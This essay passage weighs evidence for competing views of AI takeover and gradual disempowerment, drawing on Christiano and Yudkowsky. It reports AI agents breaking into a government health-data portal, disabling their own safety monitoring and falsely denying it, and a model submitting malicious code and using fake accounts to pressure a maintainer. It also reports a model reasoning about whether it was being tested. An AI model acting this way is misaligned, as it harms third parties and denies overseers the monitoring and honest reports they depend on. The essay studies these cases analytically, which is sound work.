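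Even a small rate can affect many people. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day (an invented figure), one in 1,300 would be about 77,000 a day. The study also found that risky conversations had become more common over the previous year, and that users tended to rate them more highly than other conversations. This fits the claim that people may choose AI that weakens their judgment because they enjoy using it.

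But the study is weak evidence that society is losing control. It measured the potential for harm, mostly without data on what users did next, and it covered only one company's product. A person who lets Claude write a message to their sister gives up a little independence, but this doesn't make the government less dependent on taxpayers. Nobody has yet done a similar study of ministers or company directors, whose reliance on AI would matter much more.

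### Nineteen incidents

Christiano expected that if the danger was real, it could be demonstrated in the laboratory. In his 2023 talk he called the strange behaviour seen by then "pretty underwhelming" and predicted much crazier examples. He also found it very plausible that experiments would show his concerns to be mistaken. So if AI had become far more capable and kept behaving well, that would have been evidence against his view.

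Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In June, one agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* describes two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so.

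A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July comes closer to the laboratory demonstrations that Christiano had in mind. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute later replayed the situation and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although it often said attacking would be harmful when researchers asked it separately.

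These cases confirm that capable AI can misbehave in strange and serious ways, but they don't show that any system was seeking influence. OpenAI said its agents' behavior might have been only "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. An agent might disable a monitor because it ignores rules to finish a task or because it wants power. Researchers could start to tell these motives apart by checking whether agents still interfere with monitoring when doing so doesn't help with the task.

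The number 19 is hard to interpret on its own because it counts only the cases that OpenAI looked for, noticed and chose to publish. Better monitoring could raise it even if agents were becoming safer. Good behaviour is becoming hard to interpret too. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK institute reported that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was in an alignment test.

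Yudkowsky imagined an AI that understood enough to avoid some actions its operators would notice and dislike. He predicted that the operators would most likely be pleased with how well it behaved. If they were frightened instead, he expected them to stop and try to align it, but fail. If they didn't then carry on, he thought somebody else would.

Companies have done somewhat better. After researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring and found gaps, OpenAI extended it to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, though Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

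Governments have mostly responded with statements. Australia's government didn't learn of the Medicare breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed.

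Yudkowsky also argued that small disasters don't necessarily prepare people for large ones. A commenter cited EgyptAir Flight 990, which crashed in 1999 with 217 people on board. American investigators blamed the first officer's actions. The crash killed about 7% as many people as the attacks of 11 September 2001 but provoked far less than 7% of the response.

So far, the response to AI incidents fits Christiano's doubt that mild failures would make people stop, but it doesn't show how people would respond to a serious failure. A breach that harmed thousands of people might lead to strict laws within weeks, or companies might fix just that fault and carry on.

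### How much should ordinary growth change anyone's mind?

AI can already do a lot while the economy looks normal, but a simple calculation shows why this is not enough to conclude that a takeover will come before AI changes the economy, and soon after AI reaches human level.

Take two hypotheses. On the short one, people lose control within two years of human-level AI. On the long one, they keep it for at least ten. All the probabilities here are illustrative. Somebody starts with 50% on each, and thinks that ordinary growth in 2026, alongside AI as capable as today's, had a 90% chance of happening if the short hypothesis is true and a 70% chance if the long one is. The probability of the short hypothesis becomes

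(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80, or about 56%.

The change is small because both hypotheses predict much the same thing for 2026. AI hasn't reached human level yet, and most people who expect a long interval think the largest economic effects will come after it does, when firms have reorganised and manufacturers have made enough robots. They would be a little more surprised than the other side by today's ordinary growth, because some of them expected weaker AI to have transformed more of the economy by now.

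Other numbers are also reasonable. If ordinary growth had only a 30% chance under the long hypothesis, the answer would be 75%. But updating separately on growth, productivity and the lack of mass unemployment would be a mistake, because they are largely the same observation, that AI hasn't yet replaced most workers. Counting it three times with the original numbers would raise the answer from 56% to 68% without any new evidence.

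The same growth figures are much stronger evidence against a slow takeoff if human-level AI is certain to arrive by 2030. Ordinary growth in 2026 might then have a 90% chance if takeoff is fast but only a 10% chance if it is slow, so seeing it would raise someone's probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 90%. People who cite the growth figures as strong evidence for an early takeover may instead be estimating how fast takeoff would be if human-level AI arrives by 2030. They would still need to argue that a fast takeoff leads to a quick loss of control.

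### What would separate the views

The speed of research after AI has taken over nearly all of it would be much better evidence. If a leading company let AI run its research for two years and its models still improved by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the fastest forecasts would probably be wrong. If progress became ten times as fast while the company's supply of chips grew at its usual rate, it would be hard to keep believing that equipment shortages would give people a decade. Outsiders could see either result only if companies reported on their internal models.

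Years without a revolt and good results on the tests that developers train on would both be weak evidence that AI systems aren't seeking influence. But Christiano's late revolt would become less likely if misbehaviour also disappeared from tests kept out of training, and the models couldn't distinguish those tests from real use.

Testing gradual disempowerment requires comparing countries instead. If it is right, governments that depend less on their citizens' work and taxes should start to spend less on them, or listen to them less, even while their economies grow. An established democracy where labour's share of income fell to 30%, but voters could still remove the government and raise their own benefits, would be a strong counterexample. It would be stronger still if the country had automated most of its police and army, because its leaders could then have ignored the vote.

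Much of this evidence would arrive only after human-level AI, when, on the short view, people would have just months left to use it. Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that in some sad scenarios there would be a tiny benefit if Christiano declared him right six months before the end. Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months and expected everything to be clearer by then, whether or not they had bet on it. Yudkowsky was less hopeful that other people would notice.
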